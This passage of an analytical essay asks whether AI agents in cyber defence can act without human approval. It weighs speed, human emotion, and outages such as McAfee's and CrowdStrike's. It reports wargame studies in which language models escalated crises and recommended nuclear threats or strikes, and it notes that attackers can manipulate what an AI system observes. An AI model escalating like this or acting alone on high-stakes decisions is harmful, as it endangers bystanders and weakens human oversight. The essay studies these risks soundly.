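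For a vital server, the company should normally wait for a person unless several independent signs point to an attack, or the likely damage is much larger than the cost of an outage. In the meantime, the agent can take a cheaper step, such as blocking the server's connections to unfamiliar outside addresses while payroll keeps running. If a mistaken block costs £500 and a correct one prevents £10,000 of the £20,000 loss, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above 500 / (500 + 10,000), or about 5%. The agent can therefore block these connections at once on an alert with an 8% chance of being a real attack, which gives the supervisor time to decide about full isolation.

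The argument that human approval is too slow is weaker for most patching. In his AFCEA essay, Geer wants patches to go live instantly when a mission is under threat, but the US military research programme he cites shortened the work of producing a patch from months to days, so another 20 minutes for approval would make little difference. Kutscher estimates that attackers now exploit weaknesses an average of seven days before a patch exists. During that week the company would have to limit the damage in other ways, and its supervisor would have time to choose them.

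## Is human judgement under attack too emotional?

Even if the argument from speed is right, a person with enough time might decide well. Another argument is that people under attack are too emotional to trust even then. This combines three separate claims: stress and fatigue may make a supervisor less skilful, anger may push people to hit back, and fear may make them freeze or do too much. Evidence for one claim doesn't support the others. The remedies also differ, because a tired supervisor needs a break and an angry one may need a colleague's opinion.

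### From the battlefield to the network

The argument comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed that armed robots could one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. Designers can leave out emotions that cloud judgement, and a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. Arkin also hoped to avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Some think this contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

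Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers came from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, for example by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so as those with low levels. But soldiers who had seen heavy combat or had signs of a mental health problem were also nearly twice as likely, so anger may not have been the cause.

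The report also can't show that a robot would behave better. Arkin himself wrote that it was too early to tell, and listed unsolved problems such as distinguishing combatants from civilians. He thought a robot might need "affective processing", roughly a counterpart to emotion, to adjust its behaviour after breaking a rule.

Few people argue that human judgement is too emotional for cyber defence, and the plainest statement of that argument comes from a critic. In *Achieving True Cybersecurity Is Impossible*, Ivan Arreguin-Toft, who teaches cybersecurity strategy at Brown University, rejects the assertion that "humans are too slow and emotional". He illustrates the assertion with the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which an official wants computers to launch nuclear missiles because 22% of officers refused to do so in a drill.

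Supporters of autonomous cyber defence, such as Kott and colleagues, usually base their case on speed instead. The policy paper *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* calls for limited autonomy "rooted in human judgment". The view closest to Arkin's appears in broader work on national security. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) says that AI models generate ideas "without human bias or emotion", but it also describes what leaders need besides ideas in a crisis.

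### Fatigue and frustration

The best-known evidence on stress comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Dykstra and Paul, in *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)*, describe four studies in which 126 of the agency's operators rated their fatigue and frustration before and after an operation. The average operation lasted about five hours. Across 361 surveys, fatigue rose by 16% and frustration by 12%.

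The survey asked operators how well they thought they had done, rather than counting their mistakes. Their answers were unrelated to the mental demand, time pressure or effort they reported. Only frustration was correlated with them, and modestly (−0.32). Accounts of the research disagree on whether performance drops. C4ISRNET's *How long is too long for a cyber operation?* (2018) reports that it does after five hours. The researchers' slides, *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations*, say that fatigue and frustration begin to compound at five hours, but that operators "always pull through with performance, but at what cost?"

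The study also made no comparison with other work, and most people would be more tired after five hours of any demanding job. Dykstra and Paul cite research on emergency management which found that stress does not always damage judgement, and that its effects depend heavily on the situation.

The findings may not apply to defenders. The operators in the study carried out "tactical" operations, which use cyber tools to achieve a specific effect on a network, such as testing an organisation's defences by playing the attacker. The NSA's announcement, *Measuring Stress in a High-Risk Environment* (2018), nonetheless describes cybersecurity operators as people who defend vital networks. Dykstra and Paul say that defensive work, unlike tactical operations, typically lacks significant time pressure, except in cases such as an attack in progress. The argument from emotion is supposed to apply during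 such an attack.

Workload scores suggest that the NSA operators' work is about as demanding as defenders' work. On a scale from 0 to 100, the NSA operators averaged 45. Other researchers recorded 57 for incident response, 52 for sorting alerts and 40 for investigating the alerts that analysts passed on. The NSA study is therefore reasonable evidence that defenders get tired and frustrated, but it can't show how much worse their decisions become as a result.

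Software has an advantage over tired people, since an agent works as well in its twelfth hour as in its first. This is a good reason to give agents routine work, especially as people's vigilance also declines during a long watch. It is a weaker reason to exclude people from important decisions, because an organisation can replace a tired supervisor with a rested one. Paul and Dykstra recommend reviewing breaks, schedules and the length of operations.

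### Anger and retaliation

Researchers have tested the effects of anger more directly, but on members of the public. For *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,848 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. Most watched a realistic television report of an attack on a railway. In one version, a cyberattack derailed a train and killed seven passengers. In another, hackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Other versions showed conventional attacks with the same results, and a control group saw no report. Everyone then rated their support for cyber or missile strikes against the attacker on a scale from 1 to 6.

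Support for retaliation was as high after a deadly cyberattack as after a deadly conventional attack. It was lowest after the cyber theft, about 0.4 points lower than after a deadly conventional attack. Participants who saw any of the attacks were angrier than the control group, and angrier people supported retaliation more strongly. Anxiety and perceived threat did not explain support for retaliation in the same way.

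However, the control group favoured retaliation as strongly as the people who had watched a deadly attack. The researchers had not expected this. A follow-up with 737 people suggested that the control group had imagined an attack with many casualties. The experiment therefore shows that people want a milder response to a theft than to a killing, which seems sensible rather than hot-headed.

The researchers also measured anger rather than inducing it, so another factor could have made the same people both angry and keen to retaliate, though they calculated that it would have to be implausibly strong. *Terrified or Enraged?* offers better evidence of cause and effect, from an experiment that encouraged different emotions in 5,499 Americans after news of terrorism. The induced anger affected support for retaliation, but the study was not about cyberattacks.

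A later analysis, *Cyberattacks, Psychological Distress, and Military Escalation* (Shandler, Gross and Canetti, 2023), combined 18 experiments on more than 6,000 people. It defined distress as a mix of anxiety, anger and perceived threat. Simulated cyberattacks caused about as much distress as conventional attacks with the same outcome (a difference of −0.07 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0). The cyberattacks raised distress by 0.70 standard deviations compared with seeing no attack. If the scores follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of the people who saw a cyberattack were more distressed than the average person who saw none.

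The combined data cover only distress. The researchers rely on other studies, including their own railway experiment, to link distress to public pressure for military action. Mukherjee, Ben Israel and Canetti argue in *Exposure to indirect terrorism and support for violence* that exposure to cyberterrorism can also turn anger against political actors at home.

None of these participants was running a network at the time, and they faced decisions that governments make. The example company's supervisor cannot launch missiles and probably doesn't know who the attacker is. Disconnecting a laptop inconveniences its user but doesn't punish the attacker. Anger might still make the supervisor careless, but the experiments did not test that.

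### Fear, hesitation and overreaction

A supervisor who fears the attacker may disconnect half the network, while one who fears blame for an outage may do nothing. Shandler and colleagues cite studies of conventional terrorism that link anxiety to support for precautions such as surveillance and to less support for military action. Neither the NSA surveys nor the railway experiment measured how fear affects a defender's decisions.

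The earlier cost formula gives a rough idea of how strong fear would have to be to change the supervisor's decision. For an alert with an 8% chance of being real, the formula supported isolating a laptop at once but investigating for 20 minutes before isolating the vital server. Fear of the attacker would have to inflate the £20,000 loss from waiting about a hundredfold to make the supervisor isolate the server too soon, but fear of blame would only have to inflate the £200 cost of wrongly isolating the laptop about ninefold to make the supervisor hesitate over it.

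When the decision is closer, less fear is needed to change it. If the alert about the server has a 70% chance of being real, the supervisor should still wait, because the threshold is 90%. A supervisor who imagined the loss as five times its real size would lower the threshold to 64% and cause an unnecessary outage. Hesitation over laptops is easier to prevent. The company can let the isolation agent handle them or promise that nobody will get into trouble for disconnecting one.

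### Restraint and concern for consequences

Governments have mostly shown restraint in cyber conflicts. Tim Stevens says in the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2021) that "states are generally reluctant to escalate network skirmishes." In 2022 Albania threatened to invoke NATO's mutual defence clause after Iranian cyberattacks shut down government websites and services, but did not follow through.

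The public shows some restraint too. Shandler and colleagues cite surveys in which people were reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack, even when its effects matched those of a conventional attack. The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) describes a study in which people generally preferred to answer a cyberattack with another cyberattack, though they wanted harsher responses to more severe attacks.

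This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that distress leads directly to retaliation. But the pattern may not hold in every case. Cyberattacks have rarely killed anyone, so governments have seldom faced the kind of attack that drew the strongest support for retaliation in the railway experiment.

Crisis games also suggest that people can be more restrained than machines, although the clearest example is nuclear rather than cyber. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes early US military attempts to replace human players with computer models. Play became more "rational" but involved more use of nuclear weapons. The usual explanation is that the computers lacked moral values and empathy. Another possibility is that the people who wrote the models' rules overstated how useful nuclear weapons would be.

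On this view, concern for consequences is part of good judgement. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* notes that leaders often need to see a crisis from the opponent's side, understand the non-material costs of war, or slow things down until tempers cool. Arreguin-Toft makes a similar point about morals, which people have and computers lack unless a programmer supplies some version of them. In *WarGames*, the official sees the officers who refuse to launch as a nuisance, but they are also a check on a mistaken order.

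The same applies to smaller decisions. A supervisor who hesitates to disconnect the payroll server because staff would not get paid has noticed a real harm. The isolation agent's decision will reflect that harm only if someone has included it in the agent's rules or score.

### Are machines calmer?

Lamparth and colleagues compared how language models and experts played a war game. They recruited 214 people with academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds and split them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. Halfway through, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused casualties on Chinese militia boats, and the teams had to plan a response. The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate teams playing the same game.

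GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the game's 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The researchers also examined whether teams that began with de-escalatory actions later turned aggressive.

| Players | Aggressive later, after an aggressive start | Aggressive later, after a de-escalatory start |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
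| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

The models were less likely than people to stay restrained, but the margins of error are wide. The human figure of 65% could be anywhere from 50% to 78%, a range that includes GPT-4's result and comes close to the other two. However, all three models were more likely than the experts to choose to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not more aggressive in every way.

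The simulated players also seemed to lack any temperament, since describing them all as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what they did. In their discussions, they made short statements and rarely disagreed, so a calm conversation did not indicate a cautious decision.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models each play eight countries at once. All five escalated at first, and none showed a significant move towards de-escalation. These models are now old, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models.

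In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. All three readily crossed nuclear thresholds. This may be less drastic than it sounds, because the nuclear steps on Payne's escalation ladder start with announcing that such weapons are "under consideration" and only later reach a strike. Under pressure, the models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never made concessions or withdrew.

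*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest test so far. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, varied the country and the wording, and repeated each question five times per model, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these GLM answers recommended threats, not use. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation (58%).

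The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions, even though only the order of the options changed between attempts. This inconsistency is a reason to doubt that a model would be calmer than a person in a crisis.

The benchmark's results show that removing human emotion does not guarantee restraint or consistency. But the benchmark has no correct answers, and its rates come from models alone, so they can't show whether a model is more aggressive than a person would be in the same position, or whether a nuclear threat was unreasonable in a given scenario.

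### Why a model without feelings can still escalate

A model can recommend an attack without hating anyone, because the goals it receives put its own side's safety first. In the Taiwan game, the president's priorities were to protect American service members, limit damage to the aircraft carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. When Lamparth and colleagues included these priorities in the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels.

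Alarming language can also affect a model's choices even if the model feels no alarm. In some questions, Jensen and colleagues added that the country's survival was in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear options more often. The two additions always appeared together, so the mention of a strike may have had more effect than the threat to survival. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when the prompt had them reason in Japanese instead of English.

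Models also learn from text that people wrote, much of it about wars, threats and revenge. A model can therefore reproduce the pattern of an angry response without being angry. Further training makes some responses less likely, but according to Lamparth and colleagues it cannot guarantee how a model will behave.

### A tool that isolates computers

These results have little bearing on the example company's isolation agent. The simulated leaders had to interpret an opponent's intentions and choose from a range of actions that included war. The isolation agent only decides whether to disconnect a computer. It can't threaten anyone, and the worst it can do is cause an outage or miss an attack. A crisis simulation mainly tests reasoning about context rather than quick containment, which Dotterrer and colleagues judge trained defensive agents to be good at.

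An isolation agent that follows fixed rules is also more consistent than a person, which is useful. It treats the same alert the same way at noon and at four in the morning, and a colleague's panic does not affect it, but it will also repeat the same mistake each time.

The simulations are more relevant if the agent runs on a language model, because its decision might then change with the wording of an alert or from one attempt to the next. The company can check this before giving the agent control by replaying an alert 50 times with small changes in wording and counting how often the agent isolates the computer. If it does so in only 30 of the 50 runs, the supervisor has good reason to keep requiring approval for its decisions, however calm its explanations sound.

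The evidence on escalation would apply much more directly if the company also let such an agent attack the intruder's own machines, because the agent would then have an opponent who could respond.

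## What goes wrong when automated defences act alone?

A defensive agent can do serious damage even without an opponent. In 2010 a widely used antivirus program misidentified part of Windows as a virus and removed it from thousands of computers. In 2024 a faulty update to another security product crashed about 8.5 million computers. Both failures spread within hours, before most affected organisations knew anything was wrong, and people spent days on the repairs.

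### One wrong judgement on thousands of computers

On 21 April 2010 the security company McAfee released update 5958, a list of patterns for recognising malicious files. Prince (2010) reports in *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* that McAfee wrote it in response to a virus that attacked important Windows files. But the pattern for this virus also matched svchost.exe, a healthy file that Windows needs to run many of its basic services. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the antivirus program quarantined or deleted the file. The computers then crashed or restarted repeatedly, and lost their network connections.

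McAfee's tests should have caught this. Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* reports that the company admitted it had not tested the update on that version of Windows together with version 8.7 of its own program. Jason (2010), a blogger who heard a McAfee engineer explain the failure, writes in *Follow-up* that another engineer had changed the test set-up to match one government customer's computers, and nobody had changed it back. This account is second-hand, but it fits what McAfee told its customers and may explain the missing test.

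McAfee said the fault occurred only where an extra scan of running programs was switched on. That scan was off by default, so the fault affected customers who had chosen stricter protection.

McAfee estimated that the update affected less than half of 1% of its business accounts, according to IT Pro's *McAfee apologises as update cripples Windows XP PCs*. That figure is a share of customers, not computers, and one customer, a Swedish telephone company, reportedly lost 17,000 computers. Reed (2010) wrote in *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System* that nearly a third of the computers at the university's health system and medical school went down. In Rhode Island, about a third of hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries, according to a report carried by Fox News.

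Repair was slow because the fault had taken the affected computers off the network. *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) explains that a central management tool seemed to have spread the bad file faster, but could not reverse the damage once the computers were disconnected. Some administrators found ways to repair machines remotely. In many offices, though, a technician had to visit each one.

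If the example company lost all 2,000 computers this way, and five technicians each needed 15 minutes per machine, the repairs would take 100 working hours, or two and a half weeks. Its isolation agent creates a similar danger because it disconnects computers. The agent should leave one protected channel open so that staff can reverse an isolation.

McAfee's failure was also very rare. Jason writes that updates came out almost daily and that this was the only such disaster in about four years, which is roughly one in 1,400 updates. An update process that works more than 99.9% of the time can still close hospitals to patients if each faulty update reaches every customer at once.

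### A faulty update with no attack behind it

An update to CrowdStrike's security software caused the outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the update as part of regular operations, meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. The software was not responding to an attack and had not mistaken anything for a threat, so the outage is evidence about automatic updates to security software, not about an agent's judgement. It still matters for autonomous defence because agents also need frequent updates and wide access to the computers they protect.

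CrowdStrike's program, known as a sensor, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch introduced in February 2024, when the company added a new type of detection rule that could refer to 21 pieces of information, although the sensor supplied only 20.

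For months the missing item did no harm, because every rule of this type accepted any value in the 21st position. The company's tests did too, so they did not expose the fault. On 19 July a new rule required a particular value there, so the sensor tried to read the missing item and Windows crashed. A separate checking program had approved the rule because it was also designed for a sensor that supplied 21 items.

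CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, an average of about 109,000 per minute. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services.

Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others needed repair by hand. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers and published instructions for manual repair. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, the number of sensors online was about 99% of what it had been the week before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete. The financial disputes have lasted much longer, and in July 2026 United Airlines was still suing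 an insurer for $5 million of its losses, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage detection rules or let customers delay them, because it designed the rules to respond to new threats "at operational speed". The rule in this case only collected data on possible attack techniques, so a delay of a few hours would probably have done customers almost no harm.

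After the outage, CrowdStrike began to release detection rules in stages too, and gave customers more control over when the rules arrive. If the first stage had covered 1% of the affected devices, the company could have stopped at about 85,000 crashes. At the example company, a first stage of 1% would be 20 computers. The other 1,980 would get each new rule about an hour later, which is a drawback when the rule addresses a fast-moving attack.

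Some of McAfee's customers had used this approach in 2010. One of Bruneau's readers described a group of test computers that received every update before the rest. Jason points out that if every customer waits for others to find the faults, nobody finds them. Some organisation has to install each update first, preferably on computers it can do without for a day.

### Tests that don't match the network

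McAfee and CrowdStrike both tested their products, but not under the conditions that caused the failures. Agents trained by trial and error have a broader version of this problem, because they also learn their behaviour in the test environment. Lohn and colleagues reported in a 2023 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that such agents struggled with new attacker tactics and with changes to the network. Newer designs aim to cope better with unfamiliar networks.

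Real networks also keep changing after training ends. CSET cites an agent for the video game Dota 2 that took ten months to train. A cyber agent that took as long might learn to defend a network that had since changed, against attacks that criminals no longer used.

More training cannot make up for something missing from the simulator. Suppose the example company trains its isolation agent on a copy of its network that has no monthly payroll run. The agent then loses no more points for isolating the payroll server on payday than on any other day. It could handle 10,000 simulated incidents well and still isolate that server on payday in its first real incident, which would stop everyone from being paid. CrowdStrike's automated tests had the same limitation. They used 12 fixed cases, all of which accepted any value in the 21st position, so repeating them a thousand times would not have revealed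 the fault.

The company could run the agent on its live network without letting it act, and compare its proposals with what the staff did. This would reveal many mistaken isolations before they caused harm. But because nothing would be disconnected, the company would not see what happens after an isolation, such as the failed logins that made its account agent lock the backup account.

### Turning the defence against its owner

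An attacker can also trigger a wrong action on purpose, and so cause disruption without getting into the network. Many organisations lock an account after several wrong passwords to stop intruders from guessing, but this lets anyone who knows a username lock out its owner by entering wrong passwords. Blocking an internet address has a similar weakness, because a whole office or many mobile phone customers may share the address and lose access together.

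Agents that learn from data may have less obvious weaknesses of the same kind. CSET warns that skilful attackers can manipulate what an AI system observes to make it reach a wrong decision of their choosing. A person can find the weakness in a lockout rule by reading the rule, but cannot find an agent's weaknesses by reading its numerical weights.

The earlier threshold for acting at once doesn't prevent provoked blocking, because it depends only on the chance that an attack is real. When someone is deliberately locking out users, an agent can correctly estimate a 99% chance of a real attack and still be wrong to lock the account, because doing so won't stop the attack. The agent therefore also needs to estimate whether its response would do more harm to the attacker or to the company's own users.

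Limiting the number of actions reduces the damage, but an attacker can exploit the limit. If the example company allows 20 laptops to be isolated an hour, an attacker could provoke 20 pointless isolations and then begin the real attack while any further isolation has to wait for the supervisor. The limit is still worth having, because without it the attacker might provoke 1,500. The company could set a separate limit for each department, so that using up one would not stop automatic isolation in the others.

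Milder responses give an attacker less to exploit. After several wrong passwords, the account agent could slow down further attempts or ask for a second proof of identity. The account's owner would lose a few seconds instead of a day's work, and someone guessing thousands of passwords would make little progress.

### Seven machines with no human help

The best early test of machines defending themselves under attack was the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016. Seven machines received unfamiliar programs, each with hidden flaws. They had to find the flaws, repair their own copies and attack their opponents' copies without human help.

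According to DARPA (2016), the machines had to find and patch flaws within seconds instead of the usual months, and they were able to do so. The agency's programme manager, Mike Walker, was amazed at how quickly they responded when opponents exploited unfamiliar flaws.

Computerworld reports, however, that they applied policies their makers had set in advance, so people had shaped their strategy before they began to act.

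The scoring made the price of a repair visible. A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, so the organisers also measured whether each program kept working. For each program in each round, they multiplied three numbers:

score = availability × security × evaluation

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1. The security score was 2 if the program withstood every attack and 1 if it did not. The evaluation score ranged from 1 to 2, depending on how many opponents the machine could successfully attack. Installing a patch took the program out of service for a round.

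Suppose a machine has ten rounds left, and a patch would stop all attacks but reduce availability to 0.9. Evaluation is the same with or without the patch, so it can be left out.

| What the machine does | What opponents do | Score over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the patch | Attack or not | 9 × 0.9 × 2 = 16.2 |
| Leaves the program alone | Attack successfully every round | 10 × 1 × 1 = 10 |
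| Leaves the program alone | Never find the flaw | 10 × 1 × 2 = 20 |

Leaving the program alone scores 20 − 10q on average, where q is the chance that opponents can exploit the flaw. Patching scores better only when q is above 38%. A machine that repaired every flaw it found would therefore lose points, even if every repair worked. The threshold depends on the contest's scoring, but a company faces the same kind of choice when a patch means restarting a server.

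An earlier round showed that the number of repairs is a poor measure of success. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) describes a system that received 131 flawed programs, found vulnerabilities in 65 and rewrote 94 within 24 hours. It finished ninth, and only the top seven qualified for the final.

TechBeacon reports that Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, performed well early in the final, then crashed and did nothing for most of the last part before recovering. It still won because its lead was too large for any other machine to catch up. Earlier good performance would not protect a company in this way. If its defence works for two-thirds of the day and then stops, an attacker can do all the damage in the remaining third.

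Mayhem started working again without help, which is a small counterexample to Steve Durbin's claim in *Why We Can't Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense* (2026) that failed systems "stay down until people fix them". Durbin heads the Information Security Forum, an industry association. His claim describes the McAfee and CrowdStrike outages well, and a company could hardly rely on an unexplained recovery after a long absence. He accepts automatic containment in the first seconds of an attack, as long as the software hands over to people when its confidence drops or the stakes rise.

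The contest used programs written for it on a simplified operating system, so teams lost points if a patch broke something, but no customers were harmed. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used open-source software instead. *SoK* (2026), a paper on the later challenge, calls it a spiritual successor to the first. In the final, seven teams' systems analysed 54 million lines of code. They patched 43 of 54 planted flaws and found 18 real, previously unknown ones, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025*.

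These results are much better evidence that machines can repair real software. But the systems did not have to keep services running while opponents attacked them, so the 2016 contest remains more relevant to the downsides of defending a live network.

### Striking back at the wrong target

McAfee and CrowdStrike mainly harmed their own customers and the people who relied on those customers, but an agent that strikes back could harm people with no connection to the defender. In an interview published in *Wired* in August 2014, Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked many of the agency's secret documents, told the journalist James Bamford about a project called MonsterMind. Snowden said it would scan internet traffic for signs of a foreign attack and block the attack automatically, and that it could also fire back without human involvement.

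The NSA declined to discuss the project. Snowden's account is therefore evidence that people inside the agency considered automatic counterattack, but it doesn't establish that the agency ever used it.

Snowden objected that attackers often work through other people's computers. An attacker in China might make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the American response might then hit a Russian hospital. The program could correctly detect an attack, and even identify which machine sent the traffic, but still misidentify who was responsible.

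Blocking traffic requires much less knowledge than counterattacking the computer that sent it. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that some traffic is hostile, and 60% sure that the computer sending it belongs to the attacker rather than to another victim. Blocking the traffic has a 95% chance of being right, whoever owns the computer, but a counterattack has only a 57% chance (0.95 × 0.60) of hitting the right target. Further investigation might raise that figure, but an automatic counterattack would not leave time for it.

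The need for speed is also a weaker reason to automate counterattacks than to automate blocking. Once the agent has blocked the traffic, the defender can usually take a day to decide on a counterattack with little added harm. The exceptions are attacks that blocking can't stop and attacks that also threaten many other victims. In those cases, disabling the attacker's servers may protect everyone.

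People have successfully intervened on other people's networks without acting at machine speed. In August 2023 the US Department of Justice announced that the FBI and its foreign partners had taken over the servers behind Qakbot, the malicious program used against Capita, and removed it from infected computers around the world. Investigators had time to identify the servers and obtain a court's approval first. The operation shows that such interventions can be worthwhile, but it is not evidence for letting software make the decision.

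### When a block crosses a border

Purely defensive actions can also affect other countries. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* gives the hypothetical example of an electricity substation where software detects what appear to be malicious commands. Within milliseconds, it isolates part of the network, reroutes control traffic and blocks outside addresses. Each step makes sense locally, but a neighbouring country's grid may depend on the same connections, and its operators could lose service before anyone warned them. The paper argues that they might see the disruption as hostile.

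According to the paper, international rules make such a misunderstanding harder to resolve because they focus on what states do and intend. Here a private company's software would have acted, and no official would have chosen the result. The software would also have changed the situation before diplomats could talk. The paper therefore recommends that operators warn their neighbours, agree on communication channels in advance and keep records that outsiders can check.

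Trouble could plausibly start this way, but the paper documents no case of a government mistaking an automatic block for an attack. It also notes that grid operators tightly restrict such software and fully independent agents are still largely conceptual. For an ordinary company, a mistaken block is more likely to stop a foreign customer from logging in than to cause a diplomatic crisis.

The risk therefore depends on what the agent does and who else relies on the equipment:

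| Action | What the agent has to know | Who bears the cost of a mistake | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block traffic into the company's own network | Whether the traffic is hostile | The company and people trying to reach it | Remove the block |
| Isolate equipment that others share | Whether it is compromised, and who depends on it | The owner and its neighbours | Reconnect it, although the lost service can't be recovered |
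| Attack a computer on another network | Who controls it, and what else it is used for | Strangers, possibly in another country | Often impossible |

Most of the argument about escalation concerns counterattack, so it is a good reason not to let an agent counterattack but a much weaker reason to stop the example company's agent from isolating a laptop. Lohn and colleagues draw a similar boundary in their CSET study, which covers agents that act throughout the defended network but not beyond it.

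### The stock market comparison

Fast automated systems can also trigger one another. Paul Scharre, a former US defence official, uses the term "flash war" in *Army of None* (2018) for the risk of autonomous weapons escalating a conflict before people can intervene. The name refers to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour.

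The two main US market regulators described the sequence in a joint report that September. On a day when traders were already nervous, an investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate by trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume and made the fund's program sell faster.

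At 2:45 p.m. a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds. Its price steadied and began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Regulators also introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares. The causes are still in dispute, partly because a London trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market.

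The comparison helps explain how one program's output becomes another's signal to act. This also happened in the false attack at the example company, but that chain ended after a few steps, whereas selling in the market triggered more selling.

A chain of responses grows when each response is larger than what provoked it. Suppose two countries' agents strike back at each other, and each response hits 1.5 times as many computers as the last. After ten responses, the number of computers hit each time has grown by a factor of about 58 (1.5^10). If each response instead hits half as many as the last, the number falls to about a thousandth of what it was. This reasoning applies much more to counterattack than to containment, because blocking traffic doesn't normally give the other side's defences anything to respond to.

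Trading halts are also harder to copy than they seem, because a halt in cyber defence stops only the defenders, whereas an exchange can stop everyone who trades on it. Exchanges can also cancel a bad trade afterwards, but a hospital can't get back a day of postponed operations. Nobody could pause both sides in a conflict between two countries, because no single operator controls all the networks they might attack.

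The five-second pause was itself automatic. It gave buyers time to return, but nobody could have reviewed thousands of trades in that time. The pause is therefore stronger evidence for building limits into fast systems, such as a maximum number of isolations per hour, than for asking a person to approve each action.

### Human defenders cause outages too

Supporters of automation can reply that people also shut down systems they should have left running. In May 2021 criminals put ransomware on the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Joseph Blount, the company's chief executive, told the US Senate that staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline within about 15 minutes of starting. Staff wanted to keep the attack away from the pipeline's control systems. Fuel did not flow again for five days, and investigators found no evidence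 that the attackers had reached those systems.

The staff may still have been right, because they could not have known that at the time. Their decision shows that people can act quickly to contain an attack, and that doing so can cause enormous disruption. An agent with the same information and concern for safety might have done the same.

People also make simple mistakes. In February 2017 an Amazon engineer entered a command incorrectly and removed more servers than intended, which disrupted many websites for about four hours. The engineer was fixing a billing system, not responding to an attack, so the case shows only that a person with powerful tools can cause a large outage.

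Human error also contributed to both security software failures. People at McAfee left out an important test, and people at CrowdStrike wrote a rule that the sensor could not handle. Automation then spread those mistakes to thousands or millions of computers. Replacing the supervisor with an agent would not remove this kind of error, because people would still write the updates, design the simulator and choose the agent's goals.

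A fair comparison would need people and agents to handle the same alerts on similar networks. Researchers would have to count wrong actions, missed attacks and total computer downtime. The incident reports on McAfee and CrowdStrike contain none of this, since they describe failures without counting the attacks the same software stopped. The 2016 contest measured lost service, but no human team defended the same programs under the same conditions in that final.

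Even good data could be misleading if they covered only a few years, because they might miss a rare but serious fault. Suppose staff at the example company wrongly disconnect two computers a week for three hours each, losing 312 computer-hours a year. An agent makes half as many of these mistakes, losing 156 computer-hours a year, but there is also a 10% chance each year of a fault that disables all 2,000 computers. If repairs took 100 hours and computers were restored at a steady rate, each would be out of use for 50 hours on average, for a total of 100,000 computer-hours. That adds an average of 10,000 computer-hours a year.

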